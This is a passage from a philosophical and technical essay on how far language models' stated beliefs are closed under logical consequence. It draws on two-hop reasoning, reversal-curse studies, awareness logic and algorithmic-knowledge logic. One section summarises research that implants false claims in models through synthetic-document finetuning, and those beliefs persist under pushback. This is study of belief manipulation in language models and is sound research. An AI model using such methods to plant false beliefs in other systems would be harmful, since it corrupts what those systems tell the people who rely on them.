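Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between original and altered problems to memorisation, because every model scored 1 on the originals. But they kept only problems whose original version the models had solved correctly, so near-perfect scores were to be expected, and scores would have dropped somewhat on fresh versions even without memorisation. Their finding that scores fall as the number of steps increases is more reliable, since it compares altered problems with one another. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current systems are much stronger at mathematics, so the percentages are out of date.

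### The reversal failure

A model can also miss a consequence of a single fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could not complete "B is" with A. According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers randomly paired names and descriptions of celebrities that GPT-4 had invented. They then fine-tuned a model on sentences that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given a description, the model was no more likely to continue with the right name than with random words. The test measured the probability of the name directly, so the model had no chance to reason.

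Each description in the experiment fits exactly one person. The sentence and its reversal are therefore true in the same possible worlds, so this looks like a rewording failure. But "a penguin is a bird" does not imply "a bird is a penguin", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two terms is a fair test only when the reversed statement follows from the original.

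Even a fair test of this kind measures recall more directly than it measures what a model would affirm. To complete "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is", the model has to produce a name. The question "Is Daphne Barrington the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?" supplies the name, so a model that failed the first test might pass this one. The 2023 result is therefore strong evidence about recall but weaker evidence of a rewording failure, which concerns what the model affirms.

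Later work traced the failure to how models learn. Most language models learn to predict the next word, so a sentence that starts with the name trains them to produce the description but not the name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. If training covers only the forward direction, the correct reversed answer gets exactly the same score as every wrong one, which matches what Berglund and colleagues saw.

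Changing how models are trained can reduce reversal failures. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which is trained to predict the next word, with GLM, which has a different training objective. GLM scored about 80% on one reversal task and Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more ordinary data will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in a collection as large as the internet.

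But a model that passes the test after such training may hold two separate beliefs rather than one that it can express in two ways. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested several training methods on four sets of reversal problems and examined the models' internal activity. Reversal worked only when training had explicitly required the model to predict the missing entity. The internal evidence suggested that the models stored the forward and reversed facts as two separate entries. If that is right, the training enables reversal for the facts it covers, but there is no reason to expect the model to reverse a new fact that it sees in only one direction. These experiments tested training methods, so they don't show how often the chatbots people use in 2026 fail to reverse a fact.

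### Consequences of implanted facts

The experiments so far start from facts that a model has learned and ask what it does with them. Another approach is to make a model accept something false and see how far the change spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims of varying plausibility, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F, when it is really 350°F. They compared three methods:

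- **Prompting**, in which an instruction at the start of the conversation presents the claim as true.
- **Mechanistic editing**, which alters the parts of the model that seem to store the original fact.
- **Synthetic document finetuning**, which trains the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true. The training also includes 40,000 ordinary web documents.

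To test whether the model used the false claim, the researchers gave it three kinds of task that did not mention the claim. It might have to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model could write out its reasoning, and a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fit the false claim better than the true one.

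With prompting and with synthetic documents, the models generally applied the false claims in all three kinds of task, except for some of the most implausible ones. Mechanistic editing did badly, often changing one aspect or consequence of a fact and leaving the rest as it was, so a model could accept the new claim but answer related questions as if the old one were still true. This is close to denial, although a baking temperature makes a certain maintenance budget likely but does not entail it.

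Two features of the design weaken the success of synthetic documents as evidence of closure. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from descriptions that included implications of the false claim, so a model may have read some of these implications in training rather than inferred them. The judge also skipped answers that did not clearly favour either version, so the scores cannot show how often a model withheld judgement.

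The methods differed most when the models were told to doubt what they had learned, or when a second model argued against them over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often abandoned the false claim, while models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, except for the most implausible claims. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the true inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model relied on a claim in one task and denied the same claim in another, which goes beyond missing a consequence.

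Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3 32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, and prompted it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Extending its reasoning to about 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on how often it endorsed the claims, and beyond that length it mostly repeated itself. In the cake example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

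Reasoning helped in the two-hop experiments because the model only had to combine two facts, whereas here it would have had to give one up. A person who believes p and p → q but notices that q is false can drop p. The Qwen model rarely did this, and it seldom reversed a position it had taken early in its reasoning.

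## Awareness logic and what awareness could be in a language model

In the two-hop experiments, models recalled two facts separately but could not immediately give the answer that follows from both. In awareness logic, such a model's information settles the answer, but the answer is not among the sentences the model is aware of. Fagin and Halpern developed the logic from Levesque's distinction between implicit and explicit belief.

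### The structure

Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, sets out the structure for knowledge. The version for the beliefs of a single agent has four parts:

- W, a non-empty set of states. A state is like a possible world, but it also settles what the agent considers possible and what the agent is aware of.
- R, the accessibility relation. If R links s to t, the agent at s considers t possible, and t is accessible from s.
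- V, the valuation, which makes each atomic sentence true or false at each state.
- Aw, the awareness function, which assigns to each state s a set of sentences, Aw(s). This is the agent's awareness set at s.

"Not", "and" and "if" work as usual. Three further clauses cover implicit belief (L), awareness (A) and explicit belief (B):

- Lφ is true at s if and only if φ is true at every state accessible from s.
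- Aφ is true at s if and only if φ is in Aw(s).
- Bφ is true at s if and only if Lφ and Aφ are both true at s.

An agent can know only what is true, so the version for knowledge requires every state to be accessible from itself. Beliefs can be false, so the version for belief requires only that at least one state be accessible from each state, which is the condition that corresponds to axiom D.

For the amoxicillin example, let the states be the four possible worlds for p and q. Let world 1, where p and q are both true, be the only accessible world, and let the awareness set contain only p and p → q.

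| Sentence | True at every accessible state (L)? | In the awareness set (A)? | Explicit belief (B)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes |
| p → q | yes | yes | yes |
| q | yes | no | no |
| not-q | no | no | no |

The model implicitly believes q but does not explicitly believe it, because q is missing from the awareness set.

The definition does not restrict Aw(s), so the other closure principles can fail in the same way. An agent can be aware of two sentences but not of their conjunction, or of a sentence but not of a tautology. Schipper notes that an awareness set can even contain "φ and ψ" without "ψ and φ", and suggests that this could model people who read only the first few results of an online search.

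Representing rewording failures also requires a separate formula for each wording. If a tester translates two wordings as the same formula q, no awareness set can contain one without the other.

### Which lists of beliefs fit

Call a sentence non-modal if it does not contain L, A or B. A model's stated beliefs about amoxicillin are all non-modal. We can work out exactly which lists of such sentences the logic allows:

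If every state has at least one state accessible from it, then a set Γ of non-modal sentences is exactly the set of non-modal explicit beliefs at some state if and only if Γ is consistent.

For one direction, suppose Γ is the set of explicit beliefs at s. Some state t is accessible from s, and every sentence in Γ is true at t, so Γ is consistent.

For the other direction, suppose Γ is consistent. Take all the possible worlds as states. From every state, let the accessible states be the worlds where everything in Γ is true. There is at least one such world because Γ is consistent. Let the awareness set be Γ at every state. Each sentence in Γ is then true at every accessible state and is in the awareness set, so the agent explicitly believes it. The agent explicitly believes no other non-modal sentence, because no other sentence is in the awareness set.

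So the logic allows silence and withholding, and it allows rewording failure when the two wordings are different formulas. It does not allow a model to deny q while affirming p and p → q. It also does not allow a model to believe together the eleven sentences that a 90% rule accepts in the ten-ticket lottery, even though the probabilities behind them are coherent.

Awareness logic fits some of the experimental results but not others. A model that knows who Russ's spouse is and where she was born, but cannot say where Russ's spouse was born, fits the logic. The model that used an inverse cube law of gravity in one task and called it false in another does not, if we count both the use and the denial as expressing beliefs. GPT-4's rejection of conclusions in the test by Ward and colleagues fits only if its "no" answers expressed uncertainty rather than disbelief.

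Dropping the requirement that some state is accessible would remove this limit. With no accessible states, every sentence is trivially an implicit belief, so the explicit beliefs are whatever is in the awareness set. If that set contains p, p → q and not-q, the agent explicitly believes exactly those three sentences. Unlike on Hintikka's theory, the agent does not explicitly believe everything, but its explicit beliefs are now just a list that the states play no part in determining.

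Even with the requirement, a good fit is weak evidence that the logic is right. Suppose a model can affirm, deny or withhold judgment on each of p, p → q and q, where denying a sentence means affirming its negation. Of the 27 possible patterns, the logic allows the 21 that are consistent, while Hintikka's theory allows only 10.

Answers that look the same can also have different explanations in this logic. Suppose the model withholds both q and r, where r is "amoxicillin was first sold in the 1970s". It may be unaware of r, or it may be aware of r but have no information either way. But its other beliefs already settle q, so the logic implies that the model is unaware of q. Whether this is plausible depends on what awareness is.

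### Awareness limited to a vocabulary

In a common, more demanding version of the logic, an agent is aware of a sentence if and only if it is aware of every atomic sentence in it. Schipper calls this "awareness generated by primitive propositions". It suits economists because they often want to study people who lack a concept but otherwise reason perfectly.

In Schipper's example, a firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the value by $20, and a potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the possibility the other has in mind. The restriction keeps every sentence about the lawsuit out of the buyer's explicit beliefs without implying that the buyer reasons badly.

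For the same reason, the restriction restores closure. If an agent explicitly believes φ₁ to φₖ, which together entail ψ, and is aware of every atomic sentence in ψ, then the agent explicitly believes ψ.

1. Each of φ₁ to φₖ is true at every accessible state, so ψ is too. The agent implicitly believes ψ.
2. The agent is aware of every atomic sentence in ψ, so it is aware of ψ.
3. Therefore the agent explicitly believes ψ.

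Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, describe this as local closure, because it holds only within the agent's vocabulary.

In the amoxicillin case, p → q contains q, so anyone aware of p → q is aware of q. An agent who explicitly believes p and p → q must then explicitly believe q. A much weaker restriction, that an agent aware of an "if" sentence is also aware of its two halves, has the same effect. So to represent a model that withholds q, we have to say that it is aware of "if amoxicillin is a penicillin, people allergic to penicillin should avoid it" but not of its second half.

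The restricted logic still accounts for William III, who had no concept of nuclear war and so no view on the longer sentence. But when two equivalent sentences are built from the same atomic sentences, the agent must believe both or neither. The logic also adds only two patterns to Hintikka's ten. In one, the agent denies p but has no view on p → q because it is unaware of q. In the other, it affirms q but has no view on p → q because it is unaware of p.

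| Theory | Patterns allowed, out of 27 | Affirms p and p → q, withholds q | Affirms p and p → q, denies q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hintikka's theory, with axiom D | 10 | no | no |
| Awareness fixed by atomic sentences | 12 | no | no |
| Unrestricted awareness | 21 | yes | no |
| Unrestricted awareness, without axiom D | 27 | yes | yes |

Schipper acknowledges that the restriction is "not completely innocent", since someone who can think about each of several propositions may still be unable to think about a very complicated combination of them. That worry is reasonable for long formulas, but it doesn't apply to q, which is as simple as a sentence can be.

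### Candidates for awareness in a model

Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds four notions of awareness in Fagin and Halpern's work: being able to entertain a possibility, consciously attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time. These notions have rough counterparts in a language model, and the counterparts don't require the model to be conscious.

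**Concepts.** On this reading, a model is aware of whatever it has the concepts to represent. Elliott prefers this notion, which is the weakest of the four because attending to a proposition or deriving it requires the concepts to represent it. It could explain why a model has no beliefs about a drug developed after its training. But it cannot explain the amoxicillin case, because a model that affirms p and p → q has the concepts it needs for q. It also cannot explain the two-hop failures, since the models could recall both facts about Russ and his spouse.

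A model can also suspect that it is missing something, as when it warns that there may be drug interactions it has not considered. Fagin and Halpern's logic cannot express this thought without naming a specific fact the agent is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* adds quantifiers to the logic so that it can represent an agent who knows there are such facts without knowing what they are.

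Defining a model's awareness as the set of sentences in the text it is currently processing makes awareness easy to check but leaves out too much. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model can answer "Canberra" even if no earlier sentence in the conversation mentioned the city. We could add each sentence to the awareness set as the model writes it, but then the model would become aware of the sentence by affirming it, so awareness could not explain why the model affirmed it.

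A model could be said to be aware of **what it attends to**. Most language models have an attention mechanism, which lets them draw on earlier tokens when processing each token. A question about q makes all its tokens available to this mechanism, whether or not the model can answer, so this reading adds little to the previous one. A better version would say that a model attends to an idea when its internal activity represents that idea. But the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained identified the linking entity even in the questions it failed, so representing the intermediate idea is not enough to reach the answer.

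The awareness set could be defined as the sentences whose truth or falsity the model has worked out, or could work out in the time available. This definition fits the two-hop results best, because the model's success depended on whether it could write out the intermediate step. A theory of belief can also use computability in limited time directly, without an awareness set.

Saying that a model withholds q because it has not computed q explains nothing if the only evidence that it has not computed q is that it withholds q. Zhang and colleagues had better evidence, because they traced the failure to particular layers and reduced it by changing the design. Such evidence would be much harder to get for q in a commercial chatbot.

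### Does asking create awareness?

There is a simple argument that unawareness cannot explain withholding.

1. A model withholds q only when someone asks whether q.
2. The question presents q to the model, so the model is aware of q when it answers.
3. The model implicitly believes q, because it implicitly believes p and p → q.
4. An agent that implicitly believes q and is aware of q explicitly believes q.
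5. So the model explicitly believes q when it answers, although it does not affirm it.

Everyday cases support the second step. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of a woman reading a cookbook who knows the colour of her smartphone but isn't thinking about it. If someone asks about the colour, the knowledge becomes available to her. Unawareness explains why she didn't mention the colour earlier, and it could also explain why a model describes amoxicillin without mentioning allergies. But it wouldn't explain her saying, when asked, that she wasn't sure of the colour.

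To find out whether a sentence is a stated belief, a tester has to ask about it. If asking makes the model aware of the sentence, the model is aware of each tested sentence when it answers, so the awareness requirement excludes none of them. If the accessible worlds are also the same in every conversation and the model affirms its explicit beliefs, the list of stated beliefs must contain every tested sentence that follows from others on the list. The two-hop experiments show that this is false for at least some models. So if awareness means mention, awareness logic accounts for sampled answers no better than Hintikka's theory does.

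Awareness can, however, mean more than having a proposition brought to one's attention. Lorini and Song distinguish awareness as relevance, which covers what an agent is thinking about, from awareness as accessibility, which covers the facts whose truth the agent can assess instantly. Asking an agent a question creates only the first kind. Someone who hears "Is 391 a prime number?" understands the question at once, but may need a minute to find that 391 is 17 times 23.

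Kubono and Tojo describe a similar case, in which a chess player knows the rules perfectly but does not notice an available checkmate. They set it aside as a problem of limited resources, which their notion of awareness is not meant to capture. The amoxicillin case is more like the chess case than the smartphone case, because the model already has q in front of it and has failed to connect it with p and p → q.

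The reply succeeds against the argument as stated, since step 2 is false on the accessibility reading. But it changes what the logic explains. On this account, a model withholds q because it cannot readily assess whether q is true. That may be correct, but the explanation then depends mainly on which truths a model can readily assess, and Fagin and Halpern's clauses do not specify this.

Another option is to treat implicit belief as what the agent would believe if it became aware of the sentence. Schipper objects that becoming aware may change the agent's state of mind, so its new beliefs might not match the old implicit ones. The objection is especially strong for language models, because every question changes the context. Schipper acknowledges that implicit knowledge is less puzzling when awareness means something other than having the relevant concepts.

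### Starting from explicit belief

Fagin and Halpern define explicit belief in terms of awareness, but a logic can also start with explicit belief and define implicit belief from it. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) gives each agent a belief base, a set of sentences that need not be closed under entailment. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is in its base. It implicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every state that makes the whole base true and fits the common ground, the information that all the agents share. For example, an agent whose base contains p implicitly believes q if p → q is common ground.

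Lorini and Song add awareness to this system, but they compute it from the base. An agent is aware of an atomic sentence if that sentence appears somewhere in its base, and of a longer sentence if it is aware of all the atomic sentences in it. They show that an agent can implicitly believe a sentence and be aware of it without explicitly believing it. Their example has the same form as ours. The base contains p₁ and p₁ → p₂, so p₂ follows from the base and the agent is aware of it, but p₂ itself is not in the base.

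This answers the argument from asking. The model can be fully aware of q without explicitly believing it if it has not yet inferred q, so step 4 fails and awareness can keep its ordinary meaning. Lorini and Song also describe how an agent privately adds a sentence to its base, which is a natural way to model written reasoning. Once the model has written q, we can add q to its base for that conversation. Its implicit beliefs do not change, because q already followed from the base.

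The system does not allow more lists than Fagin and Halpern's logic does. Lorini requires each base to be consistent with the common ground, so p, p → q and not-q cannot form a base. Lorini and Song make consistency optional. An agent with those three sentences in its base would explicitly believe only those three but implicitly believe everything. Both systems translate into the logic of general awareness.

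Starting from a belief base makes sense for a language model because researchers have a list of its stated beliefs and no direct way to observe an awareness set. But calling the list a belief base does not explain what makes the model believe the sentences on it. Also, because awareness comes only from the base, an agent cannot think about a topic on which it has no explicit beliefs. Yet a model that asks what an unfamiliar drug is seems to be thinking about such a topic, unless we credit it with some trivial belief about the drug.

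### Sets of worlds instead of sentences

Elliott replaces the lists of sentences with lists of propositions, where a proposition is a set of possible worlds. At each world, the agent has one list of propositions it explicitly believes and another of propositions it is aware of. The agent must be aware of everything it believes. If it is aware of a proposition, it must be aware of its negation, and if it is aware of two propositions, it must be aware of their conjunction. An agent that is aware of anything must also believe the proposition that is true at every world.

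Apart from that, explicit belief is closed only under logical equivalence. An agent can even believe a sentence without believing what that sentence alone entails, so all 27 patterns are possible, including denial. A rewording failure is still impossible, as in the loose neighbourhood semantics. Elliott points out that the model is close in this respect to Fagin and Halpern's separate logic of local reasoning.

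Elliott uses awareness differently, to decide which consequences of an agent's beliefs are available to that agent. Someone from an isolated community might believe that Sydney is on Australia's coast but have no concept of a kangaroo. Their belief entails that Sydney is on the coast or kangaroos live on Cape York, but this is of no use to someone who cannot represent kangaroos. Elliott counts a consequence as an implicit belief only if the agent is aware of it. If someone fails to act on an implicit belief in this narrower sense, we can criticise their reasoning, at least slightly, but it would be unfair to criticise them for lacking a concept.

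By this standard, a language model that affirms p and p → q and understands the question about q falls short if it does not affirm q. The consequence is available to it in principle, but it has not made the inference.

Awareness logic still has trouble with an agent that denies a consequence of its beliefs. No world makes p, p → q and not-q all true, so an agent that believes all three also implicitly believes every proposition it is aware of, including contradictory ones. The list of its explicit beliefs remains informative, but we can no longer use its implicit beliefs to work out which consequences it could properly draw.

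### Awareness of the steps in between

Kubono and Tojo change the definition of explicit knowledge itself. They object that Fagin and Halpern's logic makes the following true for all φ and ψ:

Lφ and L(φ → ψ) together imply that if Aψ, then Bψ.

An agent therefore explicitly knows a conclusion whenever it is aware of the conclusion and its information entails that conclusion, even if it is unaware of the premises. In their example, two students face the exam question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Both have learned all the geometry they need. One is aware of every fact in the proof. The other is not thinking of the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles, and so cannot derive an intermediate step. Because the question mentions the answer, both students are aware of it, so under Fagin and Halpern's definition both explicitly know it.

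Kubono and Tojo add a second way for worlds to be indistinguishable. An agent cannot tell two worlds apart if they differ only in atomic sentences that it is unaware of. The agent explicitly knows φ if it is aware of φ and φ is true at every world that can be reached from the actual world by a series of steps. Each step connects two worlds that the agent cannot distinguish, either because its information is limited or because its awareness is.

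Within a single conversation, this does not permit the amoxicillin failure. An agent who explicitly knows p and p → q is aware of both atomic sentences, and p and p → q are both true at every reachable world, so q is too. But suppose the tester asks about p, p → q and q in separate conversations, and in each one the model is aware only of the atomic sentences that the question raises. Kubono and Tojo do not discuss this case, but their definition can be applied to it.

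We can leave out world 2, where p → q is false, and take world 1 to be the actual world. Suppose the model's information distinguishes world 1 from worlds 3 and 4, where amoxicillin is not a penicillin, but does not distinguish worlds 3 and 4 from each other. Then if amoxicillin were not a penicillin, the model would have no information about whether people with the allergy should avoid it.

| Question | Atomic sentences the model is aware of | Worlds reachable from world 1 | Explicit knowledge? |
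|---|---|---|---|
| Whether p | p | 1 | yes |
| Whether p → q | p and q | 1 | yes |
| Whether q | q | 1, 3 and 4 | no |

In the last row, worlds 1 and 3 differ only in p, which the model is unaware of, so world 3 is reachable. The model's information does not distinguish world 3 from world 4, where q is false. So the model explicitly knows p when asked about p, and p → q when asked about p → q, but it does not explicitly know q when asked about q.

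The argument from asking then supports the account. Asking about q makes the model aware of q, but not of p, the premise that connects q to the rest of the model's information. If the context also raises p, the model explicitly knows q, which would explain why writing out the intermediate step helps. The account also predicts that raising the question of whether amoxicillin is a penicillin, without answering it, would make the model more likely to affirm q, but that a neutral sentence about amoxicillin, such as one about the colour of the capsules, would not.

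The account concerns knowledge, so false premises need a version for belief. Even then, it cannot represent denial, or a failure to carry a belief over to a rewording with the same atomic sentences. It also assumes that what the text raises determines what the model is aware of. If a model can internally represent a premise that the text does not mention and still miss the conclusion, as the small model of Zhang and colleagues did, unawareness does not fully explain the failure.

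### Awareness in a conversation verifier

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an awareness structure in software that checks whether a language model's next statement is still supported by what the conversation has established. One language model, the interpreter, classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising or revising. A conventional program then updates a record of each claim, the claims that support it, and whether it still stands.

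One operation expands awareness when an utterance contains an atomic sentence that is new to the conversation. The program adds the sentence to the speaker's awareness set and splits every possible world into versions that differ on whether it is true. The number of worlds can therefore double with each new sentence, reaching as many as 32,768 in a debugging conversation with 15 propositions. The program puts questions in a queue of things to explain, which does not by itself change the worlds. But an utterance can involve several operations, so a question that contains a new atomic sentence can also expand awareness.

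The check does not use awareness. To test a statement, the program finds it in the record and follows the links to its supporting claims. The statement passes if it and every claim it rests on still stand. If a user withdraws the claim that amoxicillin is a penicillin, advice that depends on it fails. A statement missing from the record also fails, even if it follows from claims that still stand. The record works like a belief base in this respect, so if it contains p and p → q but not q, the check rejects q until someone adds it.

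He and colleagues compared how well models answered questions using the system's records and using a standard retrieval method, which looks up relevant earlier statements. One test, ReviseQA, checks whether a model can re-evaluate a conclusion as the premises change. GPT-4o was right after each of the first two changes in 63% of scenarios with the verifier and 51% with retrieval. It was right after all seven changes in 35% of scenarios with the verifier and 24% with retrieval. The gains were larger on a test in which new facts replace old ones. On questions that combine several facts, five models scored between 4% and 13% with retrieval and between 64% and 74% with the verifier.

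In these comparisons, the benchmarks supplied the updates in a structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract them from ordinary text, the results changed by less than three percentage points in the settings He and colleagues compared. On long open-ended conversations, the verifier helped only where someone had later revised a relevant premise. The verifier scored 0.249 and retrieval 0.202 in those cases, compared with 0.347 and 0.353 where no premise had been revised. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

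These results support keeping an explicit record of claims and their dependencies. They are not evidence for awareness logic, because He and colleagues did not compare the system with a version that had no awareness sets. The most relevant result is how the interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, handled the four turns in the debugging conversation that changed either what someone was aware of or whether a claim still stood. Even with full definitions and a summary of the current record, it identified the complete set of operations in only 30% of its attempts at those turns, compared with 63% over the whole conversation.

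## Belief as what a limited procedure answers

Awareness logic doesn't explain why a model that understands a question about q would fail to affirm q. One explanation is that the model did not do enough computation to reach a verdict. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994) built on this idea a logic in which an agent explicitly knows a sentence if it has a procedure that answers "Yes" to that sentence.

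### The procedure and its answers

At any moment the agent is in a local state with two parts: an algorithm A and local data d, which is all the other information the agent has. The algorithm takes a sentence φ and the data, and it always stops with one of three answers:

- "Yes" means that the agent knows φ.
- "No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is different from φ being false.
- "?" means that the algorithm cannot work out whether the agent knows φ.

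Explicit knowledge, written X, needs only one clause:

Xφ is true if and only if A(φ, d) = "Yes".

Implicit knowledge, written K, works as in the possible-worlds theory. Kφ is true if φ is true in every situation in which the agent would be in the same local state.

The clause for X allows the algorithm to return "Yes" to a falsehood, so Halpern and colleagues call X "a notion of belief".

For a language model, we can treat the trained network and its sampling settings as the algorithm, and the conversation so far as the data. Other divisions are possible, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a decryption key could belong to either part. They hoped the division would separate knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true, but a language model's network contains both facts about penicillin and whatever skill the model has at combining facts.

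The model's answers also need translating into the logic's terms. If a user asks whether people allergic to penicillin should avoid amoxicillin and the model replies "no", its reply corresponds to a "Yes" to not-q. A reply of "I'm not sure" corresponds to "No" or "?", which the logic treats alike because in both cases the agent lacks explicit knowledge of q.

The algorithm has to belong to the agent. If one program always returns "Yes" and another always returns "No", then for any given sentence, one of them correctly reports whether the agent knows it. The agent could run both, but that doesn't help unless it can tell which one to trust. Halpern and colleagues therefore make the algorithm part of the agent's local state.

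### Why closure can fail, and what soundness adds

The clause for X applies to one sentence at a time, and the algorithm's answer to one sentence need not fit its answer to another. The algorithm can return "Yes" to p, "Yes" to p → q and "?" to q. It can even return "Yes" to not-q, or give different answers to two wordings of the same claim. All 27 patterns of affirming, denying and withholding across p, p → q and q are possible. Awareness logic allowed all 27 only if the agent was allowed to regard no world as possible, but Xφ does not depend on the worlds.

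Halpern and Pucella show that for any finite set of sentences, there is an algorithmic structure in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. So no list of stated beliefs could refute the basic logic, and a good fit is not evidence for it.

The logic rules out more if the algorithm is sound, meaning that it returns "Yes" to φ only if Kφ is true and "No" only if Kφ is false. Suppose a sound algorithm returns "Yes" to p and to p → q.

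1. Kp and K(p → q) are both true, so Kq is true too, because implicit knowledge is closed under entailment.
2. The algorithm cannot return "Yes" to not-q, because the agent does not implicitly know not-q.
3. It cannot return "No" to q, because the agent does implicitly know q.
4. It must therefore return either "Yes" or "?" to q.

A sound procedure can miss a consequence only by returning neither "Yes" nor "No". This leaves the same 21 consistent patterns that awareness logic allows when the agent must regard some world as possible. If we count an agent as aware of φ whenever its procedure returns "Yes" or "No", then what the agent knows through a sound procedure is exactly what it explicitly knows under Fagin and Halpern's definition.

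Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm complete if it never returns "?". If an algorithm is both sound and complete, explicit and implicit knowledge coincide and the agent is logically omniscient again.

### Random procedures

Language models are not sound. Their answers also vary from sample to sample, so Xφ has no settled truth value. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, solve this second problem by treating the outcomes of the algorithm's coin tosses as an extra input. In a language model, the corresponding input is the sequence of random numbers that the system uses for sampling, and a fixed sequence determines the answer. The probability of Xφ is then the total probability of the sequences that lead to "Yes", and the share of "Yes" answers in 100 samples estimates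 it.

They then ask what a single "Yes" tells us about φ. An algorithm is (α, β)-reliable for φ if it returns "Yes" with a probability of at least α whenever φ is true and at most β whenever φ is false. The weight of evidence that a "Yes" gives to φ is:

P("Yes" if φ is true) / [P("Yes" if φ is true) + P("Yes" if φ is false)]

For an (α, β)-reliable algorithm that always returns "Yes" or "No", this weight is at least α/(α + β).

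Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90% of true sentences about drug allergies and 20% of false ones, and assume for now that these rates hold for each sentence individually. One "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a weight of evidence of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. Three independent "yes" answers have a likelihood ratio of 4.5³, or about 91, and a weight of about 0.99.

These weights are not the probability that the sentence is true, which also depends on how likely it was beforehand.

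| Probability beforehand | After one "yes" | After three independent "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 99% |
| 10% | 33% | 91% |
| 1% | 4% | 48% |

Evidence about φ also may not match evidence about not-φ, because the two come from different questions. A model that tends to agree with whatever the user suggests might say "yes" to both. If the model always answered yes or no, and always gave opposite answers to a sentence and its negation, the rates of 90% and 20% for φ would imply rates of 80% and 10% for not-φ, which a tester can check directly.

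### Why repeating the question adds little

The 90% and 20% rates are averages over many sentences, and two very different models could have them. One affirms each true sentence in 90% of samples and each false sentence in 20%. The other always gives the same answer to a given sentence, and affirms 90% of the true sentences and 20% of the false ones. If a tester asks about each sentence only once, the two models look the same.

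| Number of "yes" answers to one sentence | Likelihood ratio, first model | Likelihood ratio, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 91 | 4.5 |

With the second model, a hundred "yes" answers are no more informative than one. Real models probably fall in between, since some of their wrong answers stay the same in every context, as Wu and colleagues found.

Repetition works much better for one of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers. The test uses a random number to check whether n is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. For every composite n, at least half of the possible random numbers show that it is composite, so the chance that it passes ten independent rounds is at most 1 in 1,024. This guarantee applies to each composite number separately, whereas a language model's error rate is only an average over sentences.

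In *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (Halpern and Pucella, 2014), a robot's distance sensor comes from one of two factories, one of which makes more reliable sensors. The robot does not know which factory made its sensor, but all its readings come from that one sensor. It should therefore interpret the full set of readings twice, first as if the sensor were the better kind and then as if it were the worse kind, which gives a range of weights. Similarly, if a tester does not know whether the model would affirm a sentence every time, true or false, three "yes" answers have a weight anywhere from 0.5, which favours neither side, to 0.99.

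Repeated samples show how often the model affirms a sentence, which is all an acceptance rule needs. A source likely to make different mistakes is a better check on whether the sentence is true.

The same problem can arise within a single answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised model that draws a hypothesis, generates reasoning conditioned on it, and then reports an answer and a confidence level. The later steps tend to agree with the hypothesis because they depend on it, so a long argument for q may provide little independent support.

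### Belief within a budget

When a model reasons before it answers, the answer can depend on how long it reasons. Testers can control this with a technique called budget forcing, described in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026). The tester stops the reasoning after a chosen number of tokens, usually adds a marker that ends it, and samples an answer. This suggests a definition:

A model believes φ within budget k if it affirms φ in at least 90% of samples when it reasons for at most k tokens.

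The model reasons anew for each sample, and if it finishes early, the tester takes its answer. The 90% figure is the acceptance rule used earlier. The tester still has to fix the wording and the context.

As k grows, the set of beliefs can both gain and lose members. The affirmation rates below are invented.

| Budget in tokens | p | p → q | q | Believed within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 95% | 60% | p, p → q |
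| 200 | 97% | 95% | 94% | p, p → q, q |
| 4,000 | 97% | 82% | 80% | p |

With no reasoning, the model misses q. With 200 tokens, it has room to combine the premises. With 4,000, its reasoning often brings up patients whose allergy records are wrong, which lowers its confidence in both the conditional and the conclusion. The last two rows satisfy the probability bounds given earlier, so a model can lose a belief without reasoning badly.

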